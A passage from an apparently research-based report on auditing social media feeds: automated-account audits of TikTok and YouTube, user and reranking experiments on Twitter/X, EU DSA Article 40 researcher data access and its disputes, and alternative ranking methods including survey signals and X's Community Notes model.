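For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) created 30 TikTok accounts and ran them for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day. After about seven seconds of each video, a language model classified it as related to mental health or not. A third of the accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest, a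 third did the opposite, and a third watched every video for six to eight seconds.

Mental health videos eventually made up about 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11–13% for accounts that avoided them and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. No account liked or followed anything, so watching alone produced the difference. The search phrases barely affected these totals. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while those whose searches expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. Some potentially harmful videos reached every group.

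This supports the European Commission's claim that TikTok's feed repeats what people watch, but it doesn't show that the videos become more extreme. *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of rabbit holes of extreme content on TikTok for war or mental health, though recommendations grew more alike for accounts interested in food or beauty care. The two results are compatible, since 18 of a day's 40 videos could be about depression without becoming more extreme as the day goes on.

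Results also depend on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts. In their most informative test, 32 accounts each started with 25 videos on one of four topics. For the next 15 days they watched, liked and bookmarked every recommended video that matched their topic and opinion, as well as any cooking video. Each topic had eight accounts, which together received:

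| Topic | Videos on that topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics settled at roughly 60–80% of the feed, while cooking displaced the other three topics. A researcher might have called TikTok's feed obsessive after testing only politics, but would have found no rabbit hole after testing only climate change. Cooking is very popular, so a less popular topic might not have displaced vaccines so completely.

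*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts. It found no meaningful rise in ideological extremity as the accounts followed one recommendation after another, but a growing share of the recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

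Automated accounts are particularly good for checking what a platform tells its users, because researchers have the account's complete history. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) found that TikTok attributed 34% of its recommendations to comments that the test account had never made. Real users might assume they had forgotten a comment, but the researchers could rule that out. Their test proves that the explanation was false, but does not show why TikTok chose the videos.

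### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether TikTok shows more body-image videos to accounts registered to 15-year-old girls than to otherwise identical accounts registered to boys. The researcher expects shares of 15% and 10%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every video were an independent draw, each group would need

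n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680 videos

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The second bracket measures how much the shares vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many videos.

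But videos in one feed are not independent, since an account that gets one body-image video is likely to get others. With 100 videos per account and a correlation of 0.05 between videos in the same account, the researcher must multiply the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 4,060 videos, or 41 accounts. Collecting 1,000 videos per account instead of 100 would only reduce this to 35 accounts, so adding accounts helps much more than running each one for longer.

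Jamie and colleagues used five accounts per condition, with roughly 290 videos per account. If the correlation in their data was also 0.05, each condition carried as much information as about 94 independent videos. That is enough to distinguish 45% from 20%, which takes about 50, but not 12% from 18%, which takes about 550. Their main result is therefore much better supported than the smaller difference between accounts that avoided mental health videos and accounts that treated all videos alike. The true correlation may be higher, which would weaken both results.

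Labelling errors increase the required sample too. Jamie and colleagues compared their language model's labels with a person's on 100 videos. The model scored 0.77 for recognising mental health videos and 0.65 for harmful ones, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Such errors make groups look more similar even when error rates are equal across groups, although Jamie and colleagues argue that they matter less in a comparison because they should affect all groups alike. If software catches 80% of body-image videos and wrongly flags 5% of others, true shares of 10% and 15% appear as 12.5% and 16.25%. The researcher would then need about 1,370 independent videos per group, twice as many as before.

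### Noise, bans and outdated results

Two accounts that behave identically can still get very different feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran such a pair and found that the videos in the two feeds shared only about 10% of their hashtags on average. The study they were repeating, from about three and a half years earlier, had found 35%. Without such a pair for comparison, a researcher could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of age or gender.

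The results also depend on how similarity is measured. When Mosnar and colleagues measured the share of hashtags that videos had in common, most feeds in other countries looked almost unrelated to American ones. Similarity was about 65% when they counted a single matching hashtag as full similarity, compared with 80–90% between American accounts.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, reduce the noise by cloning accounts. They build up one account's viewing history and copy it, so that each copy starts from the same point and can then give TikTok different feedback. Pressing "Not interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce an unwanted topic. But once accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic often came to dominate their feeds again. This is public evidence for the Commission's allegation, based on secret tests, that the button's effect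 wears off.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier audits used its website. The difference matters because TikTok may not record all likes and follows made on the website. Mosnar and colleagues, who used the website, requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found that the viewing history was almost complete but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only on the website. Mosnar and colleagues had concluded that watching a video now influences the feed more than following its creator, the reverse of the earlier finding, but this may partly reflect follows that TikTok never recorded. Pecher and colleagues' accounts also used the website, so TikTok may have ignored their likes and bookmarks too.

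Platforms try to remove automated accounts, with good reason, since spammers and foreign propagandists use them. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers could not run the test. A platform could also leave suspected test accounts running and show them a tamer feed, which would be harder to notice than a ban. Automated test accounts usually breach the platform's terms, though Pecher and colleagues argue that the DSA permits them for research on systemic risks.

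Even a sound audit goes out of date. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat the earlier TikTok studies, partly because code was missing or incomplete and partly because the website kept changing. To find out whether a platform has fixed its feed, a regulator needs someone to maintain the test and run it before and after the change.

Automated accounts are also poor imitations of people. The bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) watched about 500 videos a day. The median user watches around 90, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). Most test accounts are new and have one or two interests, while a real user may have years of history and several unrelated interests. Because bots have no preferences of their own, testing with them also can't show whether users wanted what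 they were shown.

### What real people see, and whether they want it

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's personalised feed with a chronological one for 806 American users. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and covered the page while it did so. The researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all these tweets, about 20 each, in random order.

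The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
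| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. The equivalent figure for how much people wanted to see the tweets is only 52%. People slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, and these ratings suggest that much of the extra time did not come from showing people tweets they valued more.

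Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the 20 or so. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

However, most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently disliked insults mainly when they were the target. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without a larger share of tweets from the reader's own side. Nobody used either feed, and the ranked feed supplied about half the available tweets. A platform could choose from many more, including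 civil posts from political opponents.

The main audit used a Chrome extension, which can't record what people see in a phone app. The extension also attracted participants who were younger (53% were aged 18 to 34, versus 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%) than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The ranked feed included tweets from accounts that people didn't follow, so the comparison combines the effect of adding tweets with the effect of re-ordering them. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem in a later audit of X by examining which posts the algorithm promoted from accounts that people already followed.

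*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* made a similar comparison in 2023 with a smaller group of volunteers. For 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, but the confidence interval ran from 5% to 43%. The algorithm also seemed to show them 11% less content from right-leaning accounts, though the confidence interval included an increase.

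Donated data can cover phone use and longer periods. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. These records show real behaviour, but not what the same person would have seen under a different ranking. Platforms decide how far back the records go. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) found that YouTube supplied viewing history for the account's lifetime, TikTok for about six months and Instagram for two weeks at most.

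Few people complete the data donation process. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never returned, so at most 227 people, or 14% of those invited, donated. If people who are embarrassed by how much they watch are less likely to donate, the data will make compulsive use look rarer than it is.

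### Experiments that change the feed

Researchers have to change a feed's ranking for some people at random to find out how ranking affects them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model identified posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties. The extension then displayed the feed in a new order, with a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

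The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants whose feeds ranked such posts lower became about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those whose feeds contained more such posts became about 2.5 degrees colder. Random assignment makes this good evidence that ranking caused the change, but the interval includes effects close to zero, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

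The extension could only re-order posts that X had already sent. To add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. Creators kept writing for X's usual algorithm, so the experiment could not show how they would respond if the whole platform changed its ranking. People also drop out of such experiments. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested alternative rankings, 17,095 people installed an extension but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

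X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, which made a longer experiment possible. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Data from an optional browser extension showed that news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, which contained more posts by political activists and more conservative content.

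People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right in their views on policy and current events. Switching in the other direction had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after turning it off. Users who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey missed.

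This asymmetry makes a well-known null result less reassuring. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. By then, years of ranking may already have shaped whom those users followed. For the same reason, Milli and colleagues' chronological feed doesn't show what Twitter would be like without an algorithm.

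### Exposure is not the same as harm

Showing people more slanted material does not necessarily change their minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. The fourth experiment assigned people a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed the same.

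The slanted recommendations affected what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes towards gun control or the minimum wage. This is strong evidence that a few slanted recommendations don't radicalise most viewers. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

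Such groups are central to the concern about weight-loss and self-harm videos. Researchers can use a bot to test a feed full of extreme dieting videos, but they can't ethically assign a 15-year-old to one. They could remove such videos from some teenagers' feeds and see whether those teenagers do better, but participants would have to agree, and those who agree might not be the ones most at risk.

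Evidence of exposure can be enough for the DSA's duty to assess foreseeable risks. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites an audit in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram encountered harmful content more quickly and more often than older users' accounts. Jamie and colleagues cite another audit that found nearly equal rates of exposure for youth and adult accounts on TikTok. The two audits differ on whether children fare worse, but neither suggests that a child's account gets much protection.

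### Compared with access from inside

Company code, logs and experiments provide different information. X's published code shows exactly how much more a predicted reply counts than a predicted like, which no outsider could have worked out precisely from the feed. What the trained network has learned to predict can't be read from that code. An outside test measures the combined effect of the scoring weights, the network and the posts available that week, and researchers can't easily separate these effects.

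Measuring how common a problem is requires the platform's logs. Researchers can use thirty test accounts to show that TikTok will give someone a feed in which 45% of the videos are about mental health, but only TikTok can count how many of its roughly 170 million EU users get that many. Researchers can't calculate this from the test accounts because they chose how those accounts would behave.

Company experiments can also detect much smaller effects. In the earlier example of a new ranking model, the share of users who stayed longer than they wanted rose from 20.0% to 20.6%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 70,000 people in each group, many times more than Gauthier and colleagues had in total. The researchers also had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, which X could have checked. But a company chooses which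 experiments to run and which results to release, whereas Gauthier and colleagues could publish theirs without asking X.

Outside tests are therefore especially useful for helping regulators and auditors decide what to ask for. DSA auditors must test an algorithm if they have "reasonable doubts" about it, and a well-designed outside audit could raise such doubts. Given Jamie and colleagues' results, for instance, an auditor could ask TikTok how many teenagers have feeds in which more than 45% of the videos are about mental health, and how that number changes when TikTok turns off its measures against repetition.

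## Data access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to some company records that outside tests can't replace. One route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. The other covers internal data, such as what the feed showed each user and the results of company experiments. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications for internal data opened, regulators had not approved any.

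### From voluntary access to a legal right

Researchers used to rely on tools that companies offered voluntarily. Twitter let academics download posts for free through its API, an interface that lets software request data, but ended free access in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Even the academics who ran experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election needed the company's agreement. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and the ways to get it.

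Article 40(12) has required very large platforms to share public data since 2023. Researchers apply directly to the company, which decides whether they qualify. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), they don't have to work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

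Under Article 40(4), researchers can also request non-public data, but they must belong to a research organisation and a regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers" for one particular project. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator, the national DSA regulator, of the country where the platform has its EU base. In most cases that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 very large services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which entered into force on 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed rules.

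### Which data would settle a question about manipulation

The regulation's preamble gives examples of what researchers can request, including individual users' exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Suppose researchers want to know whether TikTok's feed pushes dieting videos on people who would rather see fewer of them. Each kind of data would answer a different part of the question:

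| Data | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs: which videos each user saw, when and for how long | How many users see very large numbers of dieting videos, and whether the number falls after they press "Not interested" | Whether the ranking or the users' own searches caused this |
| Ranking scores: the predictions and weights for each video the system considered | Whether predicted viewing time outweighed a predicted dislike | Whether a different ranking would have left users better off |
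| Experiment results: outcomes for users with and without a change | How much the measures against repetition reduce the number of dieting videos | Any effect the company did not measure |

Experiment results are the most valuable because they show what the ranking causes. But none of these records shows whether users endorsed what they watched. To learn that, researchers would need either the company's own surveys about regretted time or their own surveys of users who agree to have their answers linked to their logs. The regulation's preamble expressly favours combining platform data with data from other sources.

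### One request, step by step

No request has yet gone through the whole procedure, so this example is invented. A team at a Belgian university wants to test TikTok's measures against repetition. It asks for six months of exposure logs for 200,000 EU users, half of them in a control group without those measures. It also asks for the ranking scores of dieting videos and the results of TikTok's own tests.

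The team submits its application through an online portal run by the European Commission. It must prove that its members work for the university, declare their independence from commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. It must also explain why it needs each kind of data and how it will protect people's privacy. The team can apply through the Belgian coordinator, which gives an opinion, but Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it can justify the delay.

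If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the deadline and the conditions of access. It also publishes a summary.

TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say it doesn't have the data, for instance because it deletes ranking scores as soon as it has built a feed. Or it can say access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. According to the preamble, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but do not automatically justify a refusal.

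If TikTok still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline, but if it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands. All these deadlines add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. TikTok can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a company may have to challenge a reasoned request soon after receiving it.

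Because exposure logs are so personal, the regulator would probably require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse the records but not copy them. Each researcher would log in under their own name, and the operator would record their access. TikTok would have to explain the data, and couldn't restrict standard analysis software unless the reasoned request allowed it.

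The team would then publish its counts and comparisons without the underlying records. To rerun the analysis, other scientists would have to apply for the same data themselves, which could take another eight months.

### The first year of requests

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, as well as reported content, reshares outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines.

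Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that the application did not meet five of seven criteria, including proof of the researchers' status, data security and the justification for the data and period requested. All three researchers worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had submitted proof of their status in a language that is not official in Ireland.

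Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They had written the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. Much of the official guidance also came out after they had applied. They advise others to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start, which is sensible but favours large universities.

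The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, focused on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who said that regulators had approved no applications by 16 September. No study could therefore have used data from this route by that date. Weller also said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants, and that a team comparing two platforms must apply separately for each.

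Some caution is understandable, because the first approval will set a precedent and companies may contest it. But feeds change within weeks, so a team that waits eight months for data and spends six more analysing them may describe a ranking system that the company has already replaced.

### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this gap. She analysed the legal texts, the data catalogues that companies must publish and ten public consultation responses, which covered 15 of the 25 very large services. Companies tended to define data as aggregated, anonymous numbers in datasets they had already prepared. Amazon and Booking.com wanted to limit the definition to raw quantitative data, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not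 have to create new data.

Aggregated figures can hide the people most at risk. If TikTok disclosed only that its users see an average of two dieting videos a day, researchers could not tell whether everyone sees two or whether 1% of users see 101 and everyone else sees one. They would need individual records, or at least a detailed distribution, to find out.

Meta's point has some merit, since building a new logging system for every research project would be expensive. But accepting it would also protect a company that chose not to measure something, such as whether users regretted the time they spent on its platform.

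The missing definition probably matters less for research on engagement than for research in the humanities, the field Annabell worries about most. The preamble isn't binding, but it names exposure histories and A/B tests, so a company would struggle to argue that these are not data. The catalogues could help researchers learn what data exist, but Weller called them highly superficial. According to Annabell, the online fashion shop Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests. Researchers may request data that the catalogues don't list, but they can hardly describe an experiment in an application if they don't know it took place.

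### Public data that users see and researchers do not

The route to public data has produced results, but also most of the legal disputes. Meta and TikTok meet their obligation mainly through research APIs. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how complete these APIs were. They ran automated accounts on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts and all the data that reached the browser. They then searched for the same posts through the research APIs.

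Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, summarise the results:

| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts missing from the research API | 49%, because the account had too few followers | 18–23% within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules |
| Data fields available to researchers | 100 of 236 | 32 of 186 |

The share of missing TikTok posts was about twice as high for political content. Some data fields were also missing, including those showing that a platform had labelled a post or ranked it lower. A researcher could see how many likes a post received but not whether the platform had tried to limit its reach. Meta also allowed only 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

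Bekavac and Mayer used only two accounts, which mostly watched political content, and both companies have since revised what they share. The percentages may therefore not hold for other topics or the current tools. Even so, the posts came from feeds that recommend only public content, so it is hard to see why half the Instagram posts did not count as publicly accessible.

In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over access to public data. The Commission alleged that their procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The findings against Meta also covered its tools for reporting illegal content, which the company must make easier to use, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier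 to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

### The decision against X

The Commission's first non-compliance decision under the DSA, in December 2025, fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the text of the decision, which a US congressional committee published in January 2026. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It later had three employees working on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, a single-month figure that others have since quoted as X's general acceptance rate.

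The Commission also found that X could not exclude researchers for working outside the EU or having no institutional affiliation, or steer them towards paid access, which cost $5,000 a month or more for the equivalent data. It rejected X's requirement that research deal "directly and exclusively" with systemic risks in the EU, since a study of elections worldwide can help explain risks to European elections.

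In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to introduce free access and faster screening, and must then undergo an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, particularly the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without specifying how much. They want the auditor to compare the API's data with what users see. This would test the data itself, whereas an auditor who checked only for an application form and a fee waiver could approve an API with half the posts missing.

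X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government objects to the EU's reach over American companies and to holding Musk personally liable. Neither objection concerns researchers' access to data, so the court could accept both without rejecting the Commission's interpretation of Article 40. The Commission said it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026).

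Researchers can also go to court themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation, access to public data about Hungary's April election until the end of June, with no quota. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and the group that supported its case, explain why the ruling matters in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026). The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue where they are based. Otherwise DRI would have had to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

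In 2025 a lower Berlin court agreed that DRI could demand data from X but found that the matter was not urgent enough for an interim order, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. Other German courts don't have to follow the 2026 ruling, and they could also find a request for data on compulsive scrolling not urgent enough, since it isn't tied to an election date.

### Scraping, and access outside the EU

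Researchers who can't get data from a company can use software to collect public posts, a practice known as scraping. Platforms usually forbid this in their terms of service, and even a lawsuit that fails can cost a small organisation more than its research budget. In 2021 the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's feed after Facebook threatened it with legal action. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A US judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed.

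In its decision against X, the Commission said that contracts may not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. Researchers do not need advance permission, but X may block their software until they show that they qualify. X has agreed to change its terms but has not promised to let scrapers through, so it could still obstruct them by technical means.

The UK has no working equivalent of Article 40, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create one for research into online safety. A report by a publicly funded taskforce (Boutopoulou et al.) recommends legal protection for scraping in the public interest, easier ways for people to donate their own data, and an independent body that would obtain internal data from platforms.

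The British regulator, Ofcom, is further ahead. In February 2026 it asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures including how many users had seen harmful content. In October the companies lost a High Court challenge to these requests, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Researchers won't automatically see the figures, but they include the kind of exposure data that outside tests cannot supply.

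In the US, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create a legal right to platform data. But Congress has also put pressure on researchers in Europe. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that the House Judiciary Committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers. People who fear harassment or a visa ban may decide not to apply for data access.

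### Privacy, secrecy and independence

Companies have a good argument for strict checks on access to exposure logs. A record that someone watched 80 videos about suicide in one night is nearly as sensitive as a medical record, and removing the person's name may not make it anonymous. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed them to a political consultancy. A similar leak from an Article 40 project would harm the people whose data leaked and might end the scheme.

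The argument is much weaker for public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri observe that X could hardly call data too sensitive for researchers while selling equivalent data to anyone who pays $5,000 a month. The argument still holds for some posts, such as those that people have deleted because they regret them. But some of the posts missing from TikTok's research API had already reached millions of viewers.

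Giving researchers access could expose trade secrets and let spammers exploit detailed scores. A secure environment reduces both risks because the records never leave it. X has published the weights in its ranking formula and continues to operate, though other companies may have more to lose from disclosure.

Such an environment can also reduce researchers' independence if the company runs it. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes TikTok's system for non-academic researchers who use public data. TikTok can monitor everything they do there, and its staff check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. A company that sees which comparisons a team is making could prepare its rebuttal before the team has finished. The delegated regulation allows a third party to run the environment, which would protect the data equally well without letting the company watch.

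Researchers must also trust the company to hand over complete records. They could check these records against the viewing histories of volunteers, who would request their histories under data protection law and share them with the team. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps in the research APIs only because they had collected the same posts independently.

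## Ranking for something other than engagement

Audits, outside tests and data access can show that a feed exploits its users, but someone still has to change what the feed maximises. In the earlier two-post example, post B outscored post A by 0.34 to 0.20 because it was more likely to attract comments. A platform can rank A above B in several ways, and most large platforms already use some of them alongside engagement.

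### Changing the formula

One method is to ask people. The platform shows a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. It trains a model on the answers, and the model then estimates how any user would answer about any post. The platform adds this estimate, V, to the ranking formula with a weight v:

score = Σ w_k · P(action k) + v · V

Suppose the predicted value is 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. With v at 0.5, A scores 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 and B scores 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.44. A scores higher than B when v is above 0.28, because B is 0.14 ahead on engagement, A is 0.5 ahead on value, and 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28.

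Real predictions rarely separate posts so clearly. One platform's model predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Most estimates from a model that weak should be close to the average. If it gave A 0.49 and B 0.41, the weight v would have to exceed 1.75 to change their order. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users value while using a weight too small to change the order of most posts.

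Even so, surveys can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Survey wording matters a lot. People tend to give posts 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube once offered "not good" and four grades of praise as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Platforms can also give more weight to explicit preferences, such as following an account or closing a post. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes, partly from clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

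Language models make more detailed preferences possible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses one to label the values that posts express, then reorders a feed by the weight each user gives those values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a similar system by Kolluri and colleagues with 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness.

A quality score, by contrast, rates the post itself and is the same for every viewer. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and YouTube marks down tabloid-style videos. Such a score can catch a misleading health video that viewers enjoy and would rate highly in a survey. But it doesn't reflect differences in taste, such as one person loving long videos about bridge-building and another finding them dull.

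Limits on repetition lower a post's score when the user has already seen others on the same topic. If each further post on a topic counts 20% less than the one before, B still beats A as the third post on its topic (0.22 to 0.20) but loses as the fourth (0.17). TikTok's dispersion models similarly space out videos by theme. YouTube engineers have described a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content. Such targeting makes sense when a few people get most of the harm.

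The simplest change is to give less weight to the reactions that provocative posts attract. In the example, a comment counts ten times as much as a like. Lowering that to less than three times would put A ahead. But it would also demote a post with 20 grateful comments, so researchers have tried using language models to find the hostile posts and move only those.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of. Its best-known use is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm selects which notes everyone sees.

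X originally called the programme Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) sets out the model. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is an overall mean, i_u is the rater's general leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the model learns whatever difference in viewpoint best accounts for how people vote. It is not given labels for who is liberal or conservative.

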